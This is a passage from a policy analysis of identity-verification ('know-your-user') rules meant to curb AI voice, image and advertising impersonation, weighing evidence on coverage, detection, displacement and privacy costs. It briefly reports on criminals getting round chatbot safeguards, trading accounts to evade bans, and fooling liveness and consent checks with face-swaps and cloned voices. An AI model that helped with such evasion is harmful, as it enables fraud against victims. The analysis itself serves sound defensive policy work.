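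Such a duty would also change who pays for protection against impersonation. Meta sells it to businesses as part of a verified badge package that costs up to $349.99 a month. Under a know-your-user rule, anyone who claimed to be a particular person or business would have to prove it, whether or not the one being imitated had bought protection.

### How American businesses register their texts

The closest working example of a rule based on use is the American registration system for texts that businesses send from ordinary ten-digit phone numbers, which the industry calls "10DLC" (ten-digit long code). A company called The Campaign Registry keeps the records for mobile carriers. According to VoiceTel's *10DLC campaign registry vetting guide*, any business that uses these numbers to text customers or employees must register, even if it sends only individual, non-promotional messages.

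Suppose a dental practice in Ohio wants to text its patients reminders:

1. **It identifies itself.** The practice gives its business and legal details, including a tax number, to the company that supplies its texting software, which submits them to the registry. Deutsche Telekom's *The Campaign Registry* puts the charge at $4 a submission.
2. **The registry verifies it.** Until then, the practice can't send messages from such a number to customers of T-Mobile or AT&T, according to OpenMarket's *Things to Know Before You Start*.
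3. **It gets a score.** The registry rates the sender's reputation from 0 to 100. As *Brand and campaign registration*, a guide for users of the marketing software Customer.io, explains, a higher score lets a business send more texts.
4. **It declares a purpose.** The practice registers a "campaign", which The Campaign Registry defines as "the use case of your messaging". It can't change that use case later, Heymarket's *10DLC Glossary* notes, so a practice that also wanted to advertise tooth whitening might need a second campaign.
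5. **It files evidence.** This includes sample messages, the phone numbers it will use and, for most campaigns, records showing that recipients agreed to get texts, according to Deutsche Telekom's *10 DLC Campaigns Overview*.
6. **Others review the campaign.** The registry does not approve or reject campaigns itself. The Campaign Registry (2026) leaves that to the messaging companies between the sender and the carrier. Ordinary uses go through quickly, while sensitive ones may need extra vetting or a carrier's approval. Political senders have a vetting procedure of their own.
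7. **Carriers compare.** They use the sample messages to check that the texts fit the declared use. If the practice's number began asking patients for card details, the difference would be visible.

This is most of a know-your-user procedure. The carriers want to know who is sending messages and why, and being verified doesn't let a business send any message it likes. The score also limits how much damage a newly registered sender can do before anyone notices. But because several companies share the work, each can assume that another has checked carefully.

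The system doesn't require permission to imitate someone. The patients consent to receiving texts, but if the practice signed its reminders with the name of a dentist who had left, these steps wouldn't require her agreement. The registry also can't help with a fraudster who texts from a personal phone or uses WhatsApp.

### What a telephone company can know about a call

American carriers already authenticate some information about calls through STIR/SHAKEN, a system the largest carriers had to adopt by mid-2021. The company where a call starts adds a digital signature with one of three levels. The highest means the company knows its customer and the customer has the right to use the number. At the middle level, the company knows the customer but doesn't confirm their right to the number, and at the lowest it confirms neither. The signature makes it harder to fake a bank's number, but a fraudster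 who lawfully rents a number can get the top rating and then say anything on the call. Calls can also lose the signature when they pass through older equipment.

Carriers could extend text-message registration to automated calls. A business would register the name it shows to recipients, the purpose of the calls, a sample script and whether the voice is synthetic. If the voice belonged to a real person, the business would include that person's permission.

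The last step of the text system, comparing messages with a sample, would be harder to apply to calls. The app Tom used to call his father in his sister's voice could have registered for pill reminders, and Friday's request for a card number would plainly have fallen outside that purpose. But a carrier can't compare speech with a sample script unless it listens to the call, which few people would accept from a telephone company. The app would have to check the words against the sample before it generated the speech.

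Internet calls and chats have no equivalent registration. Singapore's new code requires WhatsApp, Telegram and five other messaging services to give users more information about unknown or suspicious contacts, such as the account's country and creation date. The services must also stop people from using profile names or pictures to impersonate the Singapore government. Chee reports that messaging platforms accounted for 23 per cent of the country's scam cases in 2025.

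### What the EU requires of marketplaces and large platforms

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to identify their traders. Before a trader can sell to consumers, the marketplace must obtain the trader's name, address and contact details, an identity document or electronic equivalent, payment account details and any trade-register number. It must make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable and complete, for instance against official databases, and must suspend traders who don't correct mistakes. Buyers can see some of the details. Small companies that run marketplaces are mostly exempt.

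This is a know-your-customer rule for sellers. It could expose someone who opens a shop under a famous brand's name, but it doesn't cover the fraudster with the economist's video, who buys advertising and sells nothing on the marketplace. A separate article requires advertisements to show on whose behalf they appear and who paid for them, but it doesn't set out an identity check like the one for traders.

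The European Commission is now trying to get advertiser verification by another route, through the Act's requirement that very large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, it accuses Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, including AI-generated videos of public figures who seem to have profited from an investment. The remedies it suggests include verification, better reporting tools and exchanging warnings with banks. If the Commission confirms this provisional finding, it could fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

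Meta rejects the finding. Stone said the company had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*). These figures don't measure how many scam advertisements Meta missed, or how many people saw the removed ones before they came down.

### Duties that grow with an account's reach

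*Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins, 2025) proposes a different trigger for identity checks, based on an account's reach. A platform would give each account a "reach score" from figures such as followers, shares and views, and use the score to place it in one of three tiers. Small accounts could stay pseudonymous. Accounts with some influence, such as local news pages, would have to prove their legal identity to the platform, which would keep it private. The largest accounts would also have to submit political, health and financial claims to independent fact-checkers before the platform spread them widely. A single viral post would move a small account into a higher tier.

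The paper's main evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators tend to add stricter entry rules as communities grow. This shows that some communities will accept such rules, but not whether the rules reduce impersonation. The most relevant example is a forum where hosts answer questions about their lives or jobs. Hosts must prove who they are, but they can do so privately and keep a pseudonym in public. The check is required because the host claims to be someone in particular, so even a host with no followers must pass it.

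Reach is a poor guide to impersonation. A romance fraudster writes to one victim at a time and would stay in the lowest tier for years. A viral fake of the economist would lead to an identity check only after it had spread, and the check would establish who had posted it, not whether she had agreed. The proposal is better suited to mass misinformation, its main concern. It acknowledges that governments could abuse identity records, and notes that some Chinese users closed their accounts when China required real names from accounts with more than 500,000 followers. It would require encryption, limits on how long platforms keep the records, and judicial oversight of disclosure.

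### When the person imitated complains

Identity checks at sign-up don't stop someone from stealing a verified account and impersonating its owner. Reuters reports that a hacker took over the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter, used it to announce that she had made money in cryptocurrency, and offered her friends the same opportunity. She reported him several times, and she estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports in all. About a month later the account was still up, and a former colleague called to tell her he had lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to a friend he trusted. By the time Meta took the account down, the hacker had defrauded at least four other military colleagues.

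Her experience was not unusual. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages a week and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of them. Reports from the authorities can get more attention. Meta acted against nearly 3.8 million scam-linked pages, accounts and other items in 2026 after sharing information more closely with the Singapore Police Force (2026).

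American law sets a deadline for removing one kind of content, intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from that person and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act would not have helped the Canadian recruiter, or the school principal whose voice the athletic director cloned, because neither case involved an intimate image.

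Extending the 48-hour rule to every kind of impersonation would invite the dishonest requests that Brookman feared under the NO FAKES Act, because neither that act nor the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives the person who posted an image a procedure for contesting a removal request. The Digital Services Act is more balanced, because anyone can report illegal content, but the platform must give reasons for removing it and let the person who posted it complain.

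A know-your-user rule could also require platforms to notify the people affected by an impersonation. If a platform's software recognised the economist's face in a stranger's advertisement, the platform would tell her, so she wouldn't have to hear about it from a victim. This would work only for people who had let the platform store a template of their face. Once the platform had confirmed the fraud, it would also warn the people who had replied to the advertisement. A warning in the first week might have saved the recruiter's colleague C$40,000.

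### Cost, mistakes and lost income

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking the unverified ones could cost it up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be up to another $7.9 billion. A company that works with Google quoted at least $20 per advertiser, which Meta's staff considered too expensive. Meta told Reuters it had turned the company down because its process was too slow. Staff thought they could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks.

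Verification would cost platforms money, but much of the income they would lose is a poor argument against the rule. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a brand or public figure. According to a November 2024 document, this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement, so a small fine would change little. Singapore's maximum has been S$1 million, though the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) mentions a proposal to raise it to S$10 million. The EU's 6 per cent fine would be about $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue, which is roughly Meta's highest estimate of the total cost of universal verification.

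Stone argued that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best with "other, higher-impact tools". The Taiwanese comparison supports him to some extent, because verified advertisers still broke the rules half as often as the others. Meta (2026) nevertheless plans for verified advertisers to bring in 90 per cent of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 per cent, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop". Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90 per cent of its advertisers. The two figures aren't equivalent, since a target based on revenue can leave many small accounts unverified, and a fraudster can pose as a low-risk business.

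Honest advertisers will sometimes fail a check. PPC Land notes that advertisers already struggle to resolve account problems through Meta's automated support, and that those targeting Thailand had seven days to verify before their advertisements stopped. A florist whose licence shows her maiden name could be unable to advertise in the week before Valentine's Day. A gentler approach, modelled on the text registry, would let new advertisers spend a small amount during the check and raise the limit once they pass. Advertisements that make financial offers or show famous people could be held until the advertiser passes the full check.

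American platforms have no general legal duty to do any of this. In September 2026 a group of nonprofits began campaigning for a model state law, the SAFE Platforms Act, that would require platforms to verify advertisers before running their ads, according to *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026).

### Passing on a permission without a name

A platform that recognises a cloned voice shouldn't have to repeat the checks done by the service that made it. Suppose Leonard, the retired curator, has agreed to let the museum advertise its audio guide in his synthetic voice. When Marta generates the clip, the voice service could attach a small signed record containing a permission number, the permitted use, the end date, the museum's name and a fingerprint of the audio. Marta's name and Leonard's consent recording would stay with the service.

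When Marta uploads the advertisement, the platform would check the signature to confirm which service had issued the record. It would also check that the fingerprint matched the clip and that the museum's name matched the advertiser it had verified itself. Without that last check, a fraudster could copy the clip and use its permission. The platform would also consult a public list of cancelled permission numbers, so that Leonard could withdraw his consent without the service learning where every clip was running. In a dispute, a court could order the service to disclose whose account was linked to the number.

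Private users have no company name to compare, so the service could put a code in the record that matches one account on one platform. Alternatively, it could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that confirms a fact without revealing the data behind it.

The platform would still have to decide whose signatures to trust, since a careless service could sign a record for anybody who ticked a box. It would also need a fingerprint that survived compression. It could not treat a missing record as proof of fraud, because an ordinary phone video would not have one either. It could reasonably require evidence of permission when an advertisement used a well-known face to sell an investment, and the fraudster with the economist's video would not have that evidence.

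On a telephone call, the record would have to travel with the carrier's signature for the number. Tom's father might then have seen on his screen, before answering, that the voice was synthetic and that Anna had approved it for pill reminders.

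## Whether the rules would reduce impersonation

A consent check would probably have stopped the athletic director, but that doesn't show that know-your-user rules would reduce impersonation much overall, because other offenders have better tools and more patience. The case for the rules rests on five premises:

1. Much impersonation passes through services the law can reach.
2. Those services can recognise when someone is using them to impersonate.
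3. The checks are hard to defeat.
4. Being identifiable deters offenders or helps the police catch them.
5. People whom a service turns away do not simply succeed with another tool.

The premises depend on each other. If services can't recognise impersonation, for example, the quality of their checks hardly matters. Deterrence is a partial exception, since a fraudster who gets through a check may still have given the service a name.

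### Which tools offenders use

Know-your-user rules can do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run at home. Open-weight voice models are now good. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a test of one called Qwen3-TTS, describes many open voice-cloning systems, several of which reportedly match human speech on standard tests. Most of those tests use clean recordings of someone reading aloud, which is easier to imitate than emotional speech, such as a daughter sobbing about a car crash, but a fraudster on a bad telephone line doesn't need studio quality.

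Developers keep releasing voice-cloning models to the public. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) accompanied the release of one that can clone a voice it wasn't trained on. The report urges anyone who builds a product with the model to consider consent checks and watermarks, but a person who runs it on their own computer can ignore this. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) notes that the large models behind near-human cloning require immense resources, but most of those resources go into training, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to do.

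There is some evidence about which tools people choose for sexual deepfakes. In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues counted search results for ten popular open-weight video models on Reddit and on Civitai, a site where people share AI models. A few of the ten dominated, and one family, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, accounted for 62 per cent of the sexual models found on Civitai and an archive of it. These shares compare open-weight models only with each other, so they don't show how much abuse happens on company-run services. Search results for sexual content are also a rough proxy for fakes of real people.

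Company-run services can contribute to impersonation. In late December 2025, after that count, users of xAI's Grok used its image-editing feature to make sexualised images of real people. Kamachee and colleagues cite estimates that Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour at its peak. Open-weight tools already existed, but Grok was easier to use.

The best evidence on fraudsters comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which studied 97,895 discussion threads about AI on cybercrime forums, from the month ChatGPT appeared to December 2025, and later added posts up to July 2026. Most of the AI that forum members had adopted came from mainstream, legitimate products. Members complained that downloadable models were slow, needed expensive hardware and gave worse results.

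That supports the first premise, but those complaints were mainly about chatbots. Open voice models seem much closer to the commercial ones, so a fraudster who wants only a cloned voice has less reason to use a company's service. The forums also contained little first-hand discussion of voice or video fraud against companies. Hughes and colleagues think more professional groups do this elsewhere. The tools used in the largest thefts are therefore the least known.

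Where offenders do use commercial services, the law could require stricter checks. *Alania-2* (2026), a technical report on a Turkish voice-cloning service, explains that its "professional" clones require a live reading and a voice match, while its instant clones need only the user's statement that the speaker agreed. The company has already built the live check and doesn't release its model's weights, so a regulator could require the check for instant clones too.

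### What a service can recognise

A service can easily recognise an upload, but identifying the speaker is much harder. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) tested software that tries to match a cloned voice to the professional actor it copies. The software attributed some clones to the wrong actor, and genuine recordings set off false alarms at similar rates. A service that relied on such matching to protect actors would sometimes accuse the wrong customer and notify the wrong victim.

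A consent check on every upload avoids this problem, because the service doesn't need to name the speaker. Matching one voice against one fresh recording is easier than searching a library of thousands.

This doesn't help when nobody uploads a voice. On the forums, Hughes and colleagues found more practical experimentation in romance fraud than in commercial voice fraud, and much of it used text, pictures and personas that didn't have to belong to a real person. Recognition is therefore weakest in an area where forum members report using AI. A service would have to infer the deception from instructions and scripts, but a script in which a lonely engineer asks about someone's day looks like one written for a novel or a companionship app.

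Holding many conversations at once can expose an impersonator. A person who writes a love story doesn't hold four hundred conversations at once under different names. A provider that sees this pattern can ask who is running the accounts and what they are for, and it would question few honest customers because few need so many personas. But it would miss a fraudster who courts three victims at a time, and some forum members are moving towards fewer, more carefully tailored conversations.

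### Forged documents, swapped faces and borrowed accounts

Criminals bought fake identity documents well before image generators became good at making them. OnlyFake, a website that ran from about 2021 to 2024, sold pictures of passports from about 56 foreign countries and driver's licences from all fifty American states. Its operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in February 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*. Customers could choose whether the picture looked like a scan or a photograph of the document on a table, and they used the pictures to get past know-your-customer (KYC) checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

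Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds. Since the site produced more than 10,000 documents, the average price was probably no more than about $120. A document check adds roughly that much to the cost of a fraud for anyone willing to use a forged picture. That wouldn't deter a gang that hopes to steal millions, but it might deter a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate.

AI has not yet made good forgeries effortless. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested unmodified, publicly available image generators. They copied a document's layout and colours but garbled small text and smoothed away the fine patterns and textures of real printing and engraving. He concludes that the generators pose a limited threat to checks that examine those details. He also suspects that OnlyFake relied mainly on ready-made templates and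 used AI, if at all, for supporting work such as portraits.

One expert judged these images by eye and did not submit any to a working verification system. His reassurance also applies only to careful checks. Some services check little more than a document's general appearance. Blurred or badly lit photographs hide the evidence an examiner would need, so a service that accepts them for its customers' convenience makes forgery easier.

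Many services therefore ask for a live face as well. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping tools and eight tools that replace the camera's image with a prepared picture. Only five of the face-swapping tools offered real-time swapping, and only three of those could feed the result into a live check. Most of the camera tools struggled to respond in time to unpredictable instructions and seemed unlikely to defeat modern systems reliably.

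The reviewers based their findings on face-swapping on claims in the tools' documentation and websites, which they did not test. They collected the tools between July 2024 and April 2025, so the results describe software that is now well over a year old. They expected the technology to improve quickly over the following 12 to 15 months and warned that the remaining barrier might soon weaken. A law that named a specific liveness check could be out of date before it took effect.

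Still, such checks do catch people. *The enforced technical mandate* (Romero-Moreno, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which a liveness check exposed someone posing as an American resident to get into a federal agency, when the false face visibly glitched.

A more durable defence would rely less on pictures. Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen-AI fraud threat mitigation guidance* (2026) describes two guides with advice from more than 130 experts on AI attacks against banks' identity checks. The guides favour passkeys (login keys stored on a person's device) and mobile driver's licences. Software can verify a mobile licence by checking the issuer's digital signature, which an image generator can't reproduce. The rules would have to allow these tools, and companies would have to accept them. Anthropic, for example, did not accept digital licences when it introduced its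 identity check.

Fraudsters can also use a real person's details. OCCRP's *Guilty Plea in New York in Massive $67 Million Identity Theft* (2026) reports on a laundering scheme that used the stolen identities of thousands of US residents. A document expert would find nothing wrong with a genuine name, birthdate and address. A live face check should help, because the thief has to look like the victim as well as know their details, but the service would then again have to detect face-swapping software.

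A fraudster can also use someone else's account. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in accounts on the main chatbot services, along with requests for help in evading bans. Someone who buys a verified account doesn't need to pass the check, because the seller already has.

A know-your-user rule would make rented accounts less useful. If the service verified the user again whenever someone asked to clone a new voice, the buyer would need the seller's face as well as his password. He could pay the seller to sit in front of the camera each time, but that would cost more and give the police a potential witness. The trade is already risky for buyers. In 2026 forum members increasingly complained about sellers who took payment for access they didn't have.

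Proof News showed that a voice clone from another tool can also get past some consent checks. This works only because the other tool lacks an effective check, so the problem is mostly that impersonators can move to tools without one.

### Whether being identifiable deters anyone

Banks have identified their customers for decades, but the available studies of how much crime this prevents examine anti-money-laundering policy as a whole, of which KYC is only a part. Their results are discouraging. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) found that the policy had less than a 0.1 per cent impact on criminal finances and cost companies more than a hundred times what the authorities recovered from criminals. RNZ's *Anti-money laundering rules ineffective, says study* (2018) reported an earlier estimate by Pol that authorities recovered about 0.2 per cent of criminal money, which was estimated at $2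 trillion a year worldwide.

These are weak grounds for saying that KYC prevents almost no crime. Pol acknowledges that the data are poorly validated and that his findings "cannot be definitive". The earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*, uses the share of criminal money that authorities seize as an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. That share doesn't measure how many crimes KYC prevents. If having to show a passport deters a would-be launderer, there is no money to seize.

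The same problem affects the evidence in favour of the policy. An article on the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz distinguishes outputs, such as arrests and seizures, from the outcome that matters, which is less crime. Supporters can point to plenty of arrests without showing that crime has fallen. Comparing countries with and without such rules would help, but *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda, 2018) observes that basically every country has a framework based on the same international recommendations, so researchers have almost no country without one to study.

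Impersonation also differs from money laundering in ways that could make identification more or less useful. A bank may learn that a customer is a criminal only from the transactions, after the crime that produced the money, while a cloning service can refuse before anyone has heard the fake. But a bank that discovers a fraud may be able to freeze the account, whereas a cloning service can't take back a recording that a victim has already believed.

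Deterrence probably works best on people who are close to the person they imitate. The athletic director had a job, a home address and a reputation in the same town as the principal. If the service had matched his face to an identity document before it made the clone, he would have known that one court order could expose him. A fraud gang abroad has much less to fear from such a check, especially if it uses someone else's identity.

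The closest direct measurement comes from Meta's tests on advertisers, in which verification alone cut scam advertisements by up to 29 per cent. The company's figures don't separate advertisers who gave up from those who failed the check. There seems to be no comparable test for voice cloning.

Identification can still help investigators after the crime. Even a stolen identity may be linked to a device, a payment or a second victim who can complain. Investigators can sometimes manage without such a record. In the OnlyFake case, they found Nazarenko even though he used several aliases, took payment in cryptocurrency and was in Romania before his extradition. But he had sold 10,000 forged documents, and nobody would mount an international operation on that scale over a single fake voicemail.

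### Where people go after a refusal

The strongest evidence of displacement comes from sexual deepfakes. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sexual deepfake websites, closed after a service provider dropped it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened on three other sites.

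To estimate what would have happened without the events, they used a method called synthetic control. For each site, they combined other pornographic sections into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the events. They then measured how far the deepfake section departed from that average over the next five months.

| Site and section | Average weekly change after the events |
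|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | about 3,294 more posts |
| Website A, deepfakes | about 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors |
| Website B, AI-generated images | about 103 more posts and 11 more newly active contributors |

Deepfake activity did not fall on any of these measures, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events moved it between sites without suppressing it. That is plausible, but displacement can't explain the whole increase. MrDeepfakes had fewer than 50,000 posts in its lifetime, and at 737 extra posts a week Website A alone would exceed that in about 16 months. Some of the increase may reflect better AI tools, which would not have affected ordinary pornographic sections in the same way. The rise on Website A also began in March, before the House vote, and 4chan had been offline for most of the two weeks before the vote.

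The study also measured the effect of announcing the Act more than the effect of enforcing it. Platforms didn't have to meet the Act's 48-hour removal deadline until May 2026, eight months after the data end, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of removals on the three sites. Their results are a good reason not to expect much from announcing a law and closing one website, but they don't show what would happen if most services enforced the same check.

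A second example is Civitai, a model-sharing site that tightened its content rules in April 2025. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, found that many of these models quickly moved to a less moderated site. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. Kamachee and colleagues describe how users then organised to save more than 5,000 of them and upload them to another platform, Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months.

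In March 2026 OpenAI closed its Sora app, one of the few services with a thorough consent check. Romero-Moreno argues that the risk remains because open-source projects offer similar capabilities with no one controlling access. If careful services close and the others stay open, safeguards will be weaker on average.

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They think it leaves out the value of reducing harm and rests on a mistaken view of how people adopt technology, since safeguards can make abuse harder for many people even if they stop nobody completely. Their best evidence is the history of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Its makers trained the first version on data that included pornography, filtered it out for the second, and appear to have let it back in for a later version, SDXL.

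| Version | Sexual models built on it and shared on Civitai |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 |
| SDXL | 19,015 |

People could have retrained the filtered version to produce sexual images, but very few did, which shows how much a modest obstacle can matter. The case also shows displacement, because users went on building with the first version, which was still available. The filter therefore did not make pornography hard to produce, although it made one tool nearly useless for it.

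The forums provide better evidence that obstacles hinder misuse. Hughes and colleagues report that by late 2024 users were frustrated because methods for getting round chatbots' safeguards often stopped working within days. Some switched to downloadable models and found them worse. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of AI companies' claims, call this compelling evidence that safeguards make large-scale criminal use harder for beginners.

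The most modest case for know-your-user rules is that making casual abuse harder is enough to justify them. Professional criminals will use open-weight models whatever the law requires. But a jealous former boyfriend or a pupil with a grudge may act on impulse, using the first tool that appears in a search. If that tool requires confirmation from the victim, they may lose interest before learning to install an open-weight model.

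The weakness in this argument is that a beginner can ask somebody else to make the images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sampled 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section and found that 86 per cent were requests for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. Other users made the images. In 2023 a seller on one of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied charged a dollar a picture.

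Having to ask a stranger is still an obstacle. The beginner has to find the right forum, hand over the victim's photographs and wait, and he may worry about blackmail. Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring how well safeguards work by tracking what such services charge. Regulators could do the same with cloned voices. If the price of a clone on criminal forums rose from a dollar after voice-cloning services introduced consent checks, that would be evidence that the checks had made cloning harder, while an unchanged price would suggest they had not.

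### What happens when the premises are combined

A simple calculation shows how quickly partial failures add up. It multiplies four shares:

reduction = share on covered services × share recognised × share stopped × share not displaced

Each share is a proportion of the cases counted in the previous step. "Share stopped", for example, is the proportion of recognised impersonations that fail the check. Suppose that 60 per cent of impersonation passes through covered services. The services recognise 80 per cent of it, their checks stop 70 per cent of what is recognised, and half of the people stopped don't succeed elsewhere. Impersonation then falls by 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.168, or about 17 per cent. These numbers and those in the table are invented, because nobody has measured any of the four shares for impersonation.

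Although each of these shares is at least half, five-sixths of the impersonation would remain. Raising the lowest share would help most. If the share not displaced rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the reduction would grow by 3.4 percentage points, to about 20 per cent. Raising the share recognised from 0.8 to 0.9 would add only 2.1 points.

| Invented case | Covered | Recognised | Stopped | Not displaced | Reduction | What matters most |
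|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 17% | Displacement |
| Few services covered | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3% | Coverage |
| Stock voice posing as an official | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 4% | Recognition |
| Consent by ticked box | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% | Strength of the check |
| Casual cloning of an acquaintance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 45% | Displacement |
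| Professional fraud | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1% | Displacement |

The shares also affect each other. If a law covered only a few services, offenders could more easily move to the rest, so the "few services covered" row probably overstates the law's effect. Covering nearly every commercial service would also reduce displacement.

The last two rows show why a single average can mislead. If half of all cases were casual and half professional, the rules would prevent about 23 per cent of cases, nearly all of them casual. But if the casual cases caused only a tenth of the financial losses, the rules would prevent less than 6 per cent of those losses. People could therefore call the policy a failure if they care most about stolen money, or a success if they care most about cases involving schools and former partners.

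The formula leaves out deterrence. If fear of being traced prevented 5 per cent of the remaining cases in the starting example, the total reduction would rise from about 17 to 21 per cent. The formula also leaves out repeat offending, which identification could reduce by making bans harder to evade.

### A thousand offenders among a million requests

Even a good filter for suspicious requests would stop more honest people than offenders, because offenders are rare. In another invented example, a voice-cloning service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 90 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, so it flags 900 malicious requests and 19,980 honest ones.

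The filter flags 900 offenders and misses 100. It also flags 2 per cent of the 999,000 honest users, or 19,980 people, so only about one in 23 flagged requests is malicious. If just 100 of the million requests were malicious, the proportion would fall to about one in 223, even though the filter would be just as accurate.

A service that banned everyone its filter flagged would therefore be making a bad mistake. Using the flag to trigger a further check is much easier to defend, and the obvious alternative is to check everybody. Suppose that the check itself stops 70 per cent of the offenders who face it:

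| | Check only flagged users | Check everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users checked | 19,980 | 999,000 |
| Offenders checked | 900 | 1,000 |
| Offenders stopped | 630 | 700 |
| Honest users wrongly refused, if 1% fail the check | about 200 | 9,990 |

Checking everyone stops 70 more offenders but requires 979,020 more checks on honest people, or about 14,000 for each extra offender. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the check. If each person reads a sentence aloud for ten seconds, the extra checks take about 2,700 hours of honest people's time in total. If the service pays $2 for each document check, the extra checks cost almost $2 million, or about $28,000 for each extra offender stopped.

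The filter would probably not keep catching 90 per cent of offenders, because they would learn which requests set it off. If its catch rate fell to 30 per cent, checking only flagged users would stop 210 offenders. Checking everyone would still stop 700, because offenders cannot avoid a check on every upload by rewording their requests.

If the service required a consent recording from everyone and an identity document only for flagged requests, about 979,000 honest users would just spend ten seconds reading a sentence, and about 20,000 would also have to show an identity document.

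## Costs to privacy, anonymous speech and access

Many objections to identity checks concern the data that services store, which companies can misuse, thieves can steal and governments can demand. A service that asks a customer to read a consent sentence aloud may keep the recording for years. If it also asks for a passport, it may store a copy beside a record of what the customer wanted said and in whose voice. Other objections concern people who can't pass the checks and small companies that can't afford them.

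### What the service has to read

Under a know-your-user rule, a company may have to read a customer's scripts, or compare them with the purpose the customer gave months earlier, as well as inspect the customer's passport. The passport check alone would not show the company anything the customer makes.

A filter that checks every script for fraud could be very intrusive for a patient who uses an AI service to rebuild her lost voice from family videos. She might speak through the service all day, to her doctor, her husband and her bank. The filter would read all of it, although nobody screens the conversations of people who can speak unaided.

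Much of the protection doesn't need a script filter. A consent check compares two recordings without examining the script. Once the service confirmed that a patient was using her own voice, it could turn the filter off for her. For other customers, software could scan each script as it arrived and store only the passages it flagged.

KYC can also involve surveillance, since banks monitor transactions for as long as an account is open. *Tear Down this Walled Garden* (Van Valkenburgh and Miers, 2025), a report for the blockchain advocacy group Coin Center, describes how authorities in Xinjiang searched financial data for Uyghurs who had stopped buying alcohol or cigarettes. The authorities took this as a sign of religious devotion and grounds for detention. A log of everything people had said through a voice service could reveal far more.

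Services can detect some impersonation only by reading the script, as when a stock voice claims to be from the tax office. A legislature that wants services to stop such calls would have to make them screen every user's scripts. If it required only consent checks, services would not need to read scripts, but they would miss these calls.

### Stolen passports and stolen voices

A store of identity documents attracts thieves. Reason's *The CHAT Act Won't Protect Kids, But it Might Break the Internet* calls such a store a "honeypot" and predicts that hackers will eventually breach it. The article opposes a 2025 bill in Congress that would require age checks for AI chatbots.

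In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. Van Valkenburgh and Miers note that the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax exposed sensitive data on more than 147 million Americans, and that criminals can use stolen personal details to get past later identity checks. Criminals can also buy photos of people holding up their passports, according to *Personhood credentials*. A leak at one service can therefore weaken the checks at others.

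To protect users' documents, a service could check a passport, record the name and the result, and delete the image the same day. But people it wrongly refuses need a way to appeal, which means someone has to look at their documents again. Discord's case suggests that appeals need the same protection as the original check.

Consent recordings are clean samples of people's voices, probably stored with their names, and a stolen voice can't be replaced the way a stolen passport can. A thief with an archive of these recordings could clone every speaker's voice and use the clones to read out the next service's consent sentence.

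The service could delete the recording too, after comparing it with the upload, and keep only a signed note that the voices matched. It would then have weaker evidence if the speaker later denied agreeing. Keeping the recording for as long as the permission lasts would settle more disputes but expose more recordings to theft.

### Anonymous leaflets in Ohio

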